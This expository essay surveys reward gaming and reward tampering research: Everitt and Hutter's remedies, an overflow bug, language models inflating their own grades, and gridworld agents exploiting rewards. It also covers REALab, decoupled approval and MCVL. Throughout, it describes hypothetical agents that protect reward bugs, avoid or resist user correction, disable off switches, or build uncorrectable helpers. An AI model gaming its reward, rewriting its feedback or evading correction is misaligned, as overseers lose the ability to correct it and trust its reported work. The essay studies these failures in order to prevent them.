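Suppose two identical change-ignoring robots share a grid with two diamonds. Each has its own goal area and expects to bring one diamond there, for a score of 1 per step. Each can also flip its diamond parameter, after which it would leave diamonds alone. Under causal decision theory, a robot gains nothing from the flip. Under evidential decision theory, a robot's flip indicates that the other robot will flip too and leave its diamond behind. The robot expects to collect both diamonds and score 2 per step, because it ignores how the flip will change its later behavior, so both robots flip their parameters and neither brings in a diamond.

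## Gaps between the intended, specified and implemented reward

An agent with sound hardware and an untouched reward memory will still pursue the wrong goal if its reward program was wrong before it first acted. The error may be a specification gap, where the designer writes down a goal that differs from what the user wants, or an implementation gap, where the programmer writes code that computes something other than the written goal.

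Everitt and Hutter take an example of a specification gap from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The designer of an elevator tries three rewards, and the program computes each one exactly as written, but only the third makes the elevator behave sensibly. People hate waiting for elevators, so the designer first rewards the elevator for keeping the total waiting time low. It picks people up promptly but fails to let them out. When the designer adds travel time to the total, the elevator serves the lower floors well but neglects the upper ones at busy times. The third reward fixes this by squaring each passenger's time, so that long waits count for much more.

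A tester can find an implementation gap by comparing the program's output with the written goal, but this test cannot reveal a specification gap because all the elevator programs would pass it.

### A score that overflows

Suppose the user wants diamonds and no rocks, and the designer correctly specifies the reward as "diamonds minus rocks". The program stores the result as a signed 8-bit number, which can hold integers from -128 to 127. Anything below -128 wraps round to the top of the range, so a score of -129 becomes -129 + 256 = 127. The designer tested the program on the small grid with three rocks, where the score never falls below -3. The robot now works on a larger grid with 129 rocks and one diamond.

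| Contents of the goal area | Diamonds minus rocks | Number the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| 128 rocks | -128 | -128 |
| 129 rocks | -129 | 127 |
| 129 rocks and the diamond | -128 | -128 |

The arrangement that gives the agent the most reward is the worst possible one for the user. The agent has a reason to keep the diamond out, because adding it would bring the score back into range. The agent has only pushed rocks, without touching the program, the program's input or the user's feedback.

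If the agent brings in one rock per step, its rewards before the 129th rock add up to -8,256, and gathering rocks beats delivering the diamond immediately only in episodes of at least 195 steps. An agent that learns by trial and error would probably never reach the 129th rock, since every rock before it makes the reward worse. A planner with query access can find the bug more easily, because it can score the finished pile without building it.

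### What the remedies do with the bug

Current-reward-function optimization removes the agent's reason to alter the reward program, but it also makes the agent optimize that program as implemented, including any bugs. The planner scores imagined futures by running the program, which returns 127 for 129 rocks, real or imagined. The planner does not use the written goal, which exists only in the designer's notes.

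When a programmer comes to replace the 8-bit number with a 16-bit one, a change-considering agent foresees that after the repair it will remove the rocks and bring in the diamond, which would reduce its score from 127 to 1 per step. It therefore has a reason to protect the bug. A change-ignoring agent accepts the repair.

World-state utility does not help either, because the agent's belief that the goal area holds 129 rocks is correct. Everitt and Hutter say that this remedy works against falsified input but not against other forms of reward gaming.

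The two forms of uninfluenceable reward learning give different results. In direct learning, the objective is the intended reward, so an agent that has learned that its user dislikes rocks should value the pile at -129. To calculate that value in Everitt and Hutter's pseudo-code, the agent infers the parameters of the intended reward and then applies a general reward rule to them. If the programmer reuses the 8-bit routine for that rule, the agent will correctly infer that each rock is worth -1 but still score the pile at 127. Direct learning avoids the bug only if the agent neither uses the faulty code to score futures nor treats the faulty program's output as reliable feedback.

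The counterfactual form uses the reward function that would have been in place if the agent had followed the safe policy of walking to the expert. Doing so would not have fixed the arithmetic, so this agent also gathers rocks, unless the expert would have found the bug.

| What the agent uses to score a future | The diamond | 129 rocks |
|---|---|---|
| The current program, applied to the believed state | 1 | 127 |
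| The program that would exist under the safe policy | 1 | 127 |
| The intended reward, computed with the 8-bit routine | 1 | 127 |
| The intended reward, computed correctly | 1 | -129 |

Everitt and Hutter suggest that the best design may be an ensemble of a change-ignoring agent, a direct learner and a counterfactual learner, which choose actions by voting or vetoing one another's plans. A majority vote would fail here because two of the three agents favor the rocks, but with a veto the direct learner would stop the plan, as long as it calculates correctly.

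### Belief states that the reward function misreads

A reward function can also compute correctly from the wrong part of the agent's belief state. Everitt and Hutter note that the function's input has to match the agent's representation of the world. They mention that designers can achieve this by training the function on that representation or by defining it in terms of the agent's observations. Defining it on observations brings back the problem of the photograph in front of the lens. Training it on the representation requires labeled examples, which may not determine which part of the representation matters.

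Suppose the belief state contains one number for the diamonds in the goal area and another for the diamonds in the camera image. The designer labels a few hundred belief states with the right reward, and the camera has a clear view in all of them, so the two numbers always agree. A reward function that uses only the real diamonds fits the labels perfectly, and so does one that uses only the image or any weighted average of the two. Suppose training happens to put a weight of 0.75 on the real diamonds and 0.25 on the image. Delivering the one diamond scores 1. Leaving the goal area empty and taping up five fakes in front of the camera scores 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. If the agent has time for both, it delivers the diamond and then covers the view with the fakes, for a score of 2.

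This agent's world model distinguishes the diamond from the picture, so the agent is not deceived. The error is in the reward function, which fails to pick out the real diamonds. A single labeled example with fakes on the lens and no diamonds behind them would correct the weights in this case, but the designer can add such examples only for disguises that someone has thought of. The reward function can also misread the world model after a later update that encodes the same beliefs differently.

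It is hard to say which gap this is. If the specification was the word "diamonds", the learned function fails to implement it. If the specification was the set of labeled examples, the function implements it perfectly and the examples were inadequate.

### Where gaming ends and tampering begins

The distinction between gaming and tampering has a similar difficulty. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that falsifying the reward function's input could count as a special case of gaming, because a function that rewards sightings of diamonds without checking that they are real is poorly specified. The revised version of their paper defines tampering by the conditions that the user assumes when relying on the reward function, so the label for the same behavior can change with what the user had in mind. If the designer of the 8-bit program assumed that the goal area would never hold more than 128 rocks,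 the agent violates that condition by adding another, and one could call this tampering. If the designer never thought about the size of the number, the agent has merely exploited a flaw.

The Super Mario bug that could let an agent rewrite its score is also ambiguous. Everitt and Hutter list it as tampering, but one could equally call it gaming, because the player presses only the permitted buttons and the game does exactly what its code specifies.

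*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* distinguishes typical reward hacking from wireheading differently. It describes typical reward hacking as exploiting a function that correctly measures what it was designed to measure but captures the goal badly, and wireheading as manipulating the measurement itself. The overflow fits neither description, because the program does not measure what its designer intended and the agent does not manipulate it.

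The agent's behavior depends on how the state is divided from the reward process, not on the choice of label. Suppose a game awards 100 points per coin and keeps the total in memory, and a series of jumps overwrites that total with 999,999. If the reward program reads the total from memory, the total is part of the state that it scores. An agent that uses the current reward function will predict that the jumps lead to a state with a total of 999,999, so it will make them. If the reward program instead counts the coins collected and treats the total only as a display, the jumps score 0.

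The claim that current-reward-function optimization removes every incentive to tamper can stand only if the first version counts as gaming rather than tampering, and the claim then covers fewer failures. If researchers may reclassify each failure as gaming after a test, no experiment can count against the remedies. They can avoid this by stating before the test which programs and parts of memory belong to the reward process.

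*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends addressing ordinary reward hacking with better specification, and wireheading with architectures that keep the reward signal out of the agent's control. Either repair would work for the coin game. The designer can reward coins instead of the total, or fix the bug that lets jumps write to memory.

### Language models and their graders

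The self-evaluation paper, from November 2025, also tested what happens when a model controls its own grade. Its experiment used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each answer received an external score, which for summaries was ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three conditions. Under "Control", the external score was the reward. Under "Honest", the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect training. Under "Selfgrade", the model's grade was the reward.

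With Llama on the summarization task, the Selfgrade reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The paper measures grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so more than half of it occurred even when the grade did not affect the reward. We can attribute the remaining 0.37 to the link between grade and reward. On film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20, and under Honest it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Some models inflated their grades but kept doing the task, such as Mistral, which still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

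A short proof in the paper predicts the result. If an action that guarantees a reward of 1 is always available, and honest work brings at most r on average, the guaranteed action brings at least 1 - r more on average. The experiment confirms this for small models and a very simple form of manipulation. According to the paper, larger models might refrain from manipulation or do it more subtly, and a model aware of its situation might inflate even grades that bring no reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

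The paper calls this behavior wireheading. It could be gaming under Everitt and Hutter's distinction, since the training program computes exactly the reward the experimenters specified and the model reports its grade through the channel they gave it. Current-reward-function optimization would not have helped, because the current reward function already returns whatever grade the model chooses.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested larger models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. Several of these have both an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In Tomato Watering, one tile makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. In Boat Race, the agent is meant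 to complete laps but earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. In one episode, GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, collecting the same reward repeatedly.

The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so a gap between the two scores does not prove that a model was seeking reward. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from -9.06 to 21.96, which suggests that much of its failure came from not knowing the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without that instruction. A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a test of whether agents resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

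Çağatan and Zhao also trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the observed reward. Training widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, because the models settled on strategies that earned reward early and never discovered the safer ones. The problem persisted when prompts encouraged exploration and when finer credit assignment identified more precisely which actions earned the reward.

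Training may also connect gaming to tampering. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites earlier findings that models which learn to game specifications can go on to tamper with rewards, and that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can spread to broader misalignment.

None of these systems used the three remedies. The results show that capable models exploit flawed rewards and graders, but not how an agent that combines the remedies would behave.

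### Treating the reward function as evidence

One reply to both gaps is that an agent should not take its reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the function that a designer supplies as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a function that makes a robot behave well there. If w is the intended reward and w̃ the supplied one, then

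P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β V).

Here V is the intended reward that a robot following w̃ would earn in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. This provides one of the things direct learning needs, a model of how the reward program relates to the user's wishes.

In the overflow example, the training environment is the small grid with three rocks and one diamond. Suppose the agent initially considers three rewards equally likely, thinks the designer chose among programs for the same three, and sets β to 1. Its memory contains the program with the overflow. That program and a correct one produce identical behavior on the small grid, so the agent cannot tell which one the designer meant.

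| Possible intended reward | Probability | The diamond | 129 rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds minus rocks | 48% | 1 | -129 |
| Diamonds minus rocks, with the overflow | 48% | 1 | 127 |
| Diamonds plus rocks | 4% | 1 | 129 |
| Average | | 1 | 4.8 |
| Worst case | | 1 | -129 |

An agent that is uncertain about the reward still gathers the rocks if it maximizes the average over possible rewards, because the two likely rewards nearly cancel out and the unlikely one determines its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent sample possible rewards and choose the plan with the best worst case, which leads it to deliver the diamond. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent applies the same worst-case rule to its world models.

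Inverse Reward Design tested its method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's training map contained only dirt, grass and the target, but 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that took the reward literally could drive through the lava. Robots that inferred the intended reward and planned for the worst case did substantially better, because they treated lava's reward as uncertain after training without it.

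In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the robot preferred a target on which both agreed. The same reasoning would help with the misread belief state. The examples fit any weighting of real diamonds and pictures, so an agent that plans for the worst case would count only the real diamonds and gain nothing by taping up pictures.

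Lavaland became harder when the robot had no direct indicator of lava, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still worked well if the designer had fitted the reward to the raw measurements. All the robots did worse if a classifier first sorted every cell into a known terrain type. Those that took the reward literally went wrong when the classifier mistook lava for the target. Inference became harder for the others because the designer's reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

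Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones and would pass by a giant pot of gold. In a grid full of diamonds, our agent would stop at 127, because under one of its hypotheses 128 diamonds count as -128. The result also depends on where the designer sets the zero point of each feature. Moving it changes the plans' values by a different amount under each possible reward, which can change which plan has the best worst case. The agent therefore needs a reference point to compare its plans with, and in early tests average behavior in the training environment worked best.

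The method needs a hypothesis close to the truth and a realistic model of the designer's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only rewards that are weighted sums of features and a simple model of error that does not cover systematic bias. The agent must also know where the designer tested the program. If it wrongly believes the tests included the large grid, it will conclude that the user wanted the pile of rocks.

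Later work still treats the written reward as unreliable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible rewards that all correlate sufficiently with the true one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers systems that use an imperfect reward to select outputs after training. It claims to prove that hacking is inevitable in this setting and proposes calibrating the selection to limit the damage.

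### Correcting the reward while the agent works

The other reply is to let the user correct the reward once the agent starts to misbehave. In the overflow example, the user can see the pile growing for 128 steps before the agent benefits. Correction works only if the agent cooperates, and Everitt and Hutter distinguish three degrees of cooperation. An agent may merely tolerate corrections. It may also maintain the user's ability to make them, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel. Finally, it may avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to.

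A change-ignoring agent tolerates corrections to its reward function, but it may act in ways that make them come too late. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent whose reward function counts diamonds and which can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds, but it starts the process anyway because more diamonds score higher under its current function. By the time the user corrects the function, neither of them can stop the process. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the reward model must always be accurate enough to reject any plan that takes control away from the user. The user can therefore fix many errors in the reward later, but not one that leads the agent to accept such a plan.

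The user also has to correct the right error. Suppose the user sees the pile of rocks, concludes that the penalty was too low, and doubles it to -2 per rock. The specification was already correct, and the faulty arithmetic is still in place. With the new penalty, 65 rocks and the diamond come to -129, which the program computes as 127, so the agent now needs only half as many rocks to trigger the error.

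## Tampering that the agent does not aim at

Even a reward program without bugs can break while the agent works, for example if a robot drives over a cable or carries a magnet past a memory chip. A change-ignoring agent has no reason to cause such damage or to prevent it.

### A short route past the reward memory

Suppose the gridworld robot can take a short route to the goal area, worth 10 points by its current reward function, or a long route worth 9. The short route passes close to the computer that stores the reward function, and taking it has a 20% chance of corrupting the function. If that happens, the robot does nothing of value afterwards.

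| | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-ignoring agent's estimate | 10 | 9 | Short |
| Change-considering agent's estimate | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 9 | Long |
| Actual expected worth to the user | 8 | 9 | |

The change-ignoring agent's world model may predict the 20% chance of corruption exactly, but the agent leaves it out of its calculation, so it would take the short route even if corruption were certain. The change-considering agent takes the short route only when the risk is below 10%, which is also what the user would want.

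Now suppose the short route passes the user's desk instead. There is a 20% chance that the user stops the robot and installs a corrected reward function, after which the robot does nothing that the old function values. The change-considering agent again compares 8 with 9 and takes the long route to avoid the user. The change-ignoring agent drives past the desk and accepts the correction. The change-considering agent is safer if the reward function is nearly right, because damage is then the greater risk, but it is more dangerous if the function is probably wrong, because it avoids correction.

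### Compromises between protection and correction

Everitt and Hutter suggest that a designer could make a change-ignoring agent more careful through the reward function, for example by subtracting points for walking over the parameter tiles. In the route example, a penalty of more than 1 point for driving close to the computer makes the agent take the long route.

If the agent loses points whenever its stored reward function changes, a penalty above 5 also makes it take the long route, since 20% of 5 is 1, but the agent then avoids the user's desk for the same reason. A penalty for entering certain places does not have this effect, as long as the user can make corrections outside those places. Listing the dangerous places is easy for two tiles, but Everitt and Hutter consider it an open question whether designers can specify such penalties robustly in more complex environments.

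Another compromise is an agent that ignores changes to only some of its parts. Suppose the user makes all corrections through an update file, and the robot ignores changes to that file but considers damage to the rest of its memory. It would then avoid the magnet and still let the user edit the file. This works only while corrections and accidents affect different parts of its memory. The robot would not guard the file against a forged update, and it would resist a user who tried to correct the rest of its memory directly.

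Because of reward learning, the combined agent expects the user's feedback to improve its later decisions, so it would take a detour to protect its record of that feedback. But it ignores changes to the program that interprets the record. If the short route endangers that program, the agent again compares 10 with 9 and takes the short route.

### When something overrides the agent's actions

Whether a trained agent takes damage to itself into account can depend on one term in its learning rule. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study environments where the agent's action may differ from the one its policy chose. For example, a supervisor might override the policy, or a damaged motor might respond wrongly.

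Many algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action. After every step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next, which depends on the next action. Q-learning assumes that the next action will be the best one available, so even if a supervisor always stops the robot in the next room, the calculation leaves out the stop. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if nothing interfered, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

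They tested four algorithms in two of the AI Safety Gridworlds. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can collect a small reward by drinking whisky on its way to the goal, but the whisky makes many of the agent's later actions random.

| Algorithm | Next action assumed in the learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
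|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the agent actually performs | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None, since they compare the total rewards of whole policies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both environments. The two that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, which is a form of self-damage. Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning even though it learns about the policy it is following, which earlier researchers had suspected was the deciding factor. The algorithms also adapted differently to oversight in another test, where a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before allowing it to act.

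Langlois and Everitt describe how a designer could get both cases right. If Q-learning receives a record of the action the agent chose, rather than the one it performed, it treats the effects of the whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, Q-learning should receive the action the agent performed. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should take into account. The method also requires the interference to depend only on what the policy would do in the current state, so it does not work with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

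### How an accident becomes a habit

The rewards in those two tests stay accurate, and only the actions change. If an accident corrupts the reward itself, an agent that learns from reward may start to repeat the accident.

Suppose a robot has learned that delivering the diamond earns a reward of 1, and it expects no reward from driving over a loose floor tile. While exploring at random, it drives over the tile, disturbs its reward memory and receives a reward of 4. With a learning rate of 0.3, its estimate for the tile rises from 0 to 1.2, which is 30% of the way to 4. This is higher than its estimate for delivering the diamond, so the robot drives over the tile again. If the reward is 4 each time, the next two estimates are 2.04 and 2.63. The robot does all this without a world model or any representation of a connection between the tile and its reward memory.

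Even a rare accident becomes likely over a long period of training. If 1% of episodes include a random drive over the tile, the chance of at least one such episode in a hundred is 63%. If the disturbed memory had returned -4, the robot would have learned to stay away from the tile, because learning from reward reinforces accidents that raise the reward and discourages those that lower it.

Once the habit forms, the robot may seldom try anything else. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a related effect in language-model agents that have to decide when to abandon a familiar action. When switching was rare in the training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer still, because it can reward only actions that the agent takes. The experiments did not involve tampering.

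Corrupted feedback can have the same effect on a learned reward function. In the gridworld with the expert and the fool, one visit to the fool might produce a reward function that sends the agent back to him and away from the expert. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend making correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback and preventing incorrect feedback from reinforcing itself. The first measure alone is not enough, because a single unlucky visit could keep the agent away from the expert permanently.

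The combined agent chooses actions by scoring plans, so a high observed reward does not by itself make it return to the tile. However, a practical planner often uses a learned component to suggest plans or to estimate what happens after the planning horizon. If the designers train that component on the observed reward, it can learn to favor returning to the tile and bias the planner toward doing so.

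### REALab's movable rewards

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a simulated 3D world for studying agents that can interfere with their feedback. Two blocks store the reward as the difference between their positions along one axis. A feedback program writes a new reward by moving one block, and the agent reads the result. If the agent pushes that block, the resulting error lasts only until the next write, but if it moves the other block, which serves as the reference point, the error is permanent.

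In their example task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the episode, but the agent has to stand on a sensor to unlock the door to it. Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved:

- An agent that learned from reward went straight to the blocks and carried them away, ignoring the apples.
- An agent that learned to imitate a demonstrator gathered apples and ignored the blocks, although it did somewhat worse than the demonstrator.
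- An agent that received advice on the long-term value of each action, and maximized this value one step at a time, gathered apples until it came right up to a block. It then picked the block up and carried it.

The third agent went near the blocks to do its work, not to tamper, but from there a single action could raise the number it read. Kumar and colleagues argue that accidental tampering is more likely when the task requires the agent to handle the things that carry its feedback. An assistant that talks to its supervisor all day, for example, has more chances to influence the feedback than a robot that moves boxes.

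In REALab, agents could complete the tasks without noticing that the blocks were movable. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. An agent that leaves distant blocks alone may therefore never have found them.

REALab measures corruption by comparing the number the feedback program wrote with the number the agent read. This does not show why they differ, and Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They recommend comparing an agent's corruption and task performance with a baseline agent's. The blocks also carry only one number at a time, which is too little for methods such as current-reward-function optimization, which needs access to a whole reward function.

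### Decoupled approval

A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), proposes a way to stop agents from learning to repeat such accidents. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks its supervisor about the other. The supervisor's score, called approval, already covers long-term consequences, so the agent needs to maximize only its immediate approval. The learning rule then changes the probability of the action the agent asked about.

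Suppose the agent can either deliver the diamond, which has a true approval of 1, or push a button, which has a true approval of 0. It chooses each option half the time, and pushing the button adds 10 to the score the agent receives at that step.

| Setup | Average score for delivering | Average score for pushing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
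| Decoupled approval, but the button raises only scores for pushing the button | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With standard learning, the agent receives the extra 10 only when it is learning about the button. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 is equally likely to arrive whichever action the agent asks about, so delivering keeps its true lead of 1 on average. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for one version of their algorithm, corruption does not change the average update. Individual scores in this example still range from 0 to 11, so learning would be noisy.

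The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score for every possible question. The last row of the table violates this assumption, as might happen if pushing the button persuaded the supervisor that buttons are good. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption also violate it. If tampering always replaced the score with a constant, the agent could learn nothing from the score.

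In the REALab experiments, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed well on the task. The decoupled version of Q-learning must correct for the agent asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the agent can still end up tampering.

Decoupled approval stops an accident from reinforcing itself, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid the accident only if the supervisor disapproves of the action that causes it. The supervisor must also understand the environment well enough to judge an action's long-term consequences.

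### Testing each update by the agent's current values

An agent can also use its own current values to decide what to learn from. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply this idea to algorithms that normally learn from the observed reward. Their method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent:

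1. The agent compares the reward it received with the prediction of its learned reward model. If the two are close, it learns from the experience as usual.
2. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the agent trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies and scores their behavior with its current reward model and its current estimates of later reward.
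4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the environment.

In the loose-tile example, the copy that learns from the reward of 4 will keep driving over the tile. The agent's current reward model gives no reward for this and a reward of 1 for delivering the diamond, so the agent discards the experience.

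MCVL learns its initial values from data that contains no reward hacking. For small gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in a safe version of each environment. For simulated robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the false rewards.

The experiments used four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In one gridworld, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from -1 to +10. In another test, a robot arm has to reach a target, but it also receives a bonus of 50 if its tip stays in a small region for 15 steps. An ordinary learner discovered the bonus while reaching for a target that happened to lie in that region, then learned to repeat the behavior that earned it. MCVL filtered out those experiences. In all seven environments, its final performance on the intended task was comparable to that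 of an agent trained on the true reward.

The long comparison between the two copies was important. Comparing the policies before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the agent's value estimates and reward model already favored the new behavior. Most gridworld tests therefore used thousands of updates for each copy. Replacing false rewards with large penalties worked less well than discarding the experiences, because the penalties discouraged the copies from learning the bad behavior, which made it harder to detect.

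A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers froze the reward model after initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions without testing any updates. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the observed penalty for taking a shortcut depends on whether a supervisor is present. In one run with a four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model until its true performance collapsed. The extra test is therefore most useful when the initial reward model is inaccurate.

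Opryshko and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from a single update. If the agent's estimate of a policy's value is always within ε of the true value, a copy trained with an accepted experience can be worse than the copy trained without it by at most 2ε. For estimates accurate to within half a point, the loss is at most one point. The limit applies to each comparison separately, so small losses could still add up over many updates.

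MCVL made training on the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Most tests used the real environment's dynamics to simulate the copies, although a learned model worked in one gridworld. In the gridworld with the bucket that makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

MCVL does not protect against a reward that the agent misunderstood from the start. If the agent learns from its initial data to value boosts in a boat race more than finishing, MCVL will accept experiences that lead to more boosts. It could also miss a slow corruption in which each reward is only slightly higher than predicted, because the agent skips the test for small differences and keeps updating its reward model.

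Like a change-considering agent, MCVL can reject legitimate corrections. If the initial reward model swaps the values of rocks and diamonds, it gives a lower score to a copy that learns from the user's correction, so the agent discards the correction. Opryshko and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated initial values can entrench bad preferences. A designer could let official corrections bypass the test, but would again need a reliable way to identify them.

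Finally, the method filters only what the agent learns, so the robot can still drive over the tile while exploring and damage its memory. In the experiments, the researchers could reset the environment afterwards, but somebody might need to repair a physical robot.

### Helpers and successors

An agent can also cause tampering by building another agent to help with its work. The remedies apply to the agent's own objective, so the helper may not have them. Everitt and Hutter do not count an agent as fully open to correction if it builds helpers that it cannot later correct or turn off.

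The combined agent evaluates a helper as it does any other part of a plan, by the helper's effect on the states the agent expects. Suppose a helper with the three remedies takes three steps longer to build than one without them. In a 100-step episode, the protected helper keeps the diamond in the goal area for 87 steps, for a value of 87. The unprotected helper gets the diamond there early enough for 90 steps, but starts to tamper after step 60. The table gives the unprotected helper's value under four assumptions about what happens after the tampering starts.

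| What happens after step 60 | Change-ignoring agent's estimate | Change-considering agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The helper adds three rocks to the goal area | 50 - 80 = -30 | 50 - 80 = -30 |
| The helper sets its own reward counter to the maximum and stops | 90 | 90 |
| The helper swaps the agent's reward parameters, and the agent replaces the diamond with three rocks | 90 | 50 - 120 = -70 |
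| The helper prepares to add rocks after step 100 | 90 | 90 |

The combined agent therefore has a reason to build a protected helper when it expects tampering to set back its current objective before the episode ends. It is indifferent to tampering that affects only the helper's own reward or has consequences only after the episode, so in those cases it favors an unprotected helper if that saves even a little time. If the helper might damage the agent's own reward process, the choice depends on whether the agent takes changes to that process into account.

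A change-ignoring agent accepts correction itself, but it may also build a helper that resists correction. The agent ignores changes to its own reward function, but a separate helper is part of its environment, so its world model predicts what the helper will do after a correction. Suppose the designer mistakenly made both the agent and the helper value rocks at +1 and diamonds at -1. The agent foresees that a corrected helper will stop bringing rocks and fetch the diamond instead. This is a loss under the agent's current reward function, so the agent has a reason to build a helper that the user cannot correct.

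Reward learning can remove part of this incentive. In the version with the expert and the fool, a helper that can use the expert's answer is worth more than one that acts only on the agent's initial guess, so the agent has a reason to keep the helper open to feedback. That reason does not extend to corrections to the helper's learning process. The agent judges the effects of those corrections by its own current learning process, and it has a reason to prevent them if it predicts a loss.

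Whether an agent installs a successor depends on whether its planner treats the new program as the agent's future self or as a separate machine. Suppose a change-ignoring agent can install a faster version of itself that has lost the reward function. If the planner treats the new version as the agent's future self, it will expect that version to pursue the current goal faster, and the agent will install it. If the planner treats it as a separate machine, it will predict that the new version does nothing useful, and the agent will not install it. A designer who wants an agent to reject faulty successors but accept corrections to itself has to specify explicitly what the planner should treat as the agent's future self.

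An agent that has a reason to build a safe helper may still fail to predict what an unsafe one will do. Kumar and colleagues point out that a single instruction from an agent to a lower-level controller can start a long sequence of actions that ends in tampering. The instruction may look like an ordinary step in a good plan. If the agent's world model predicts only that the controller will deliver the diamond, and not how, the plan gets the same score whether or not the controller tampers on the way.
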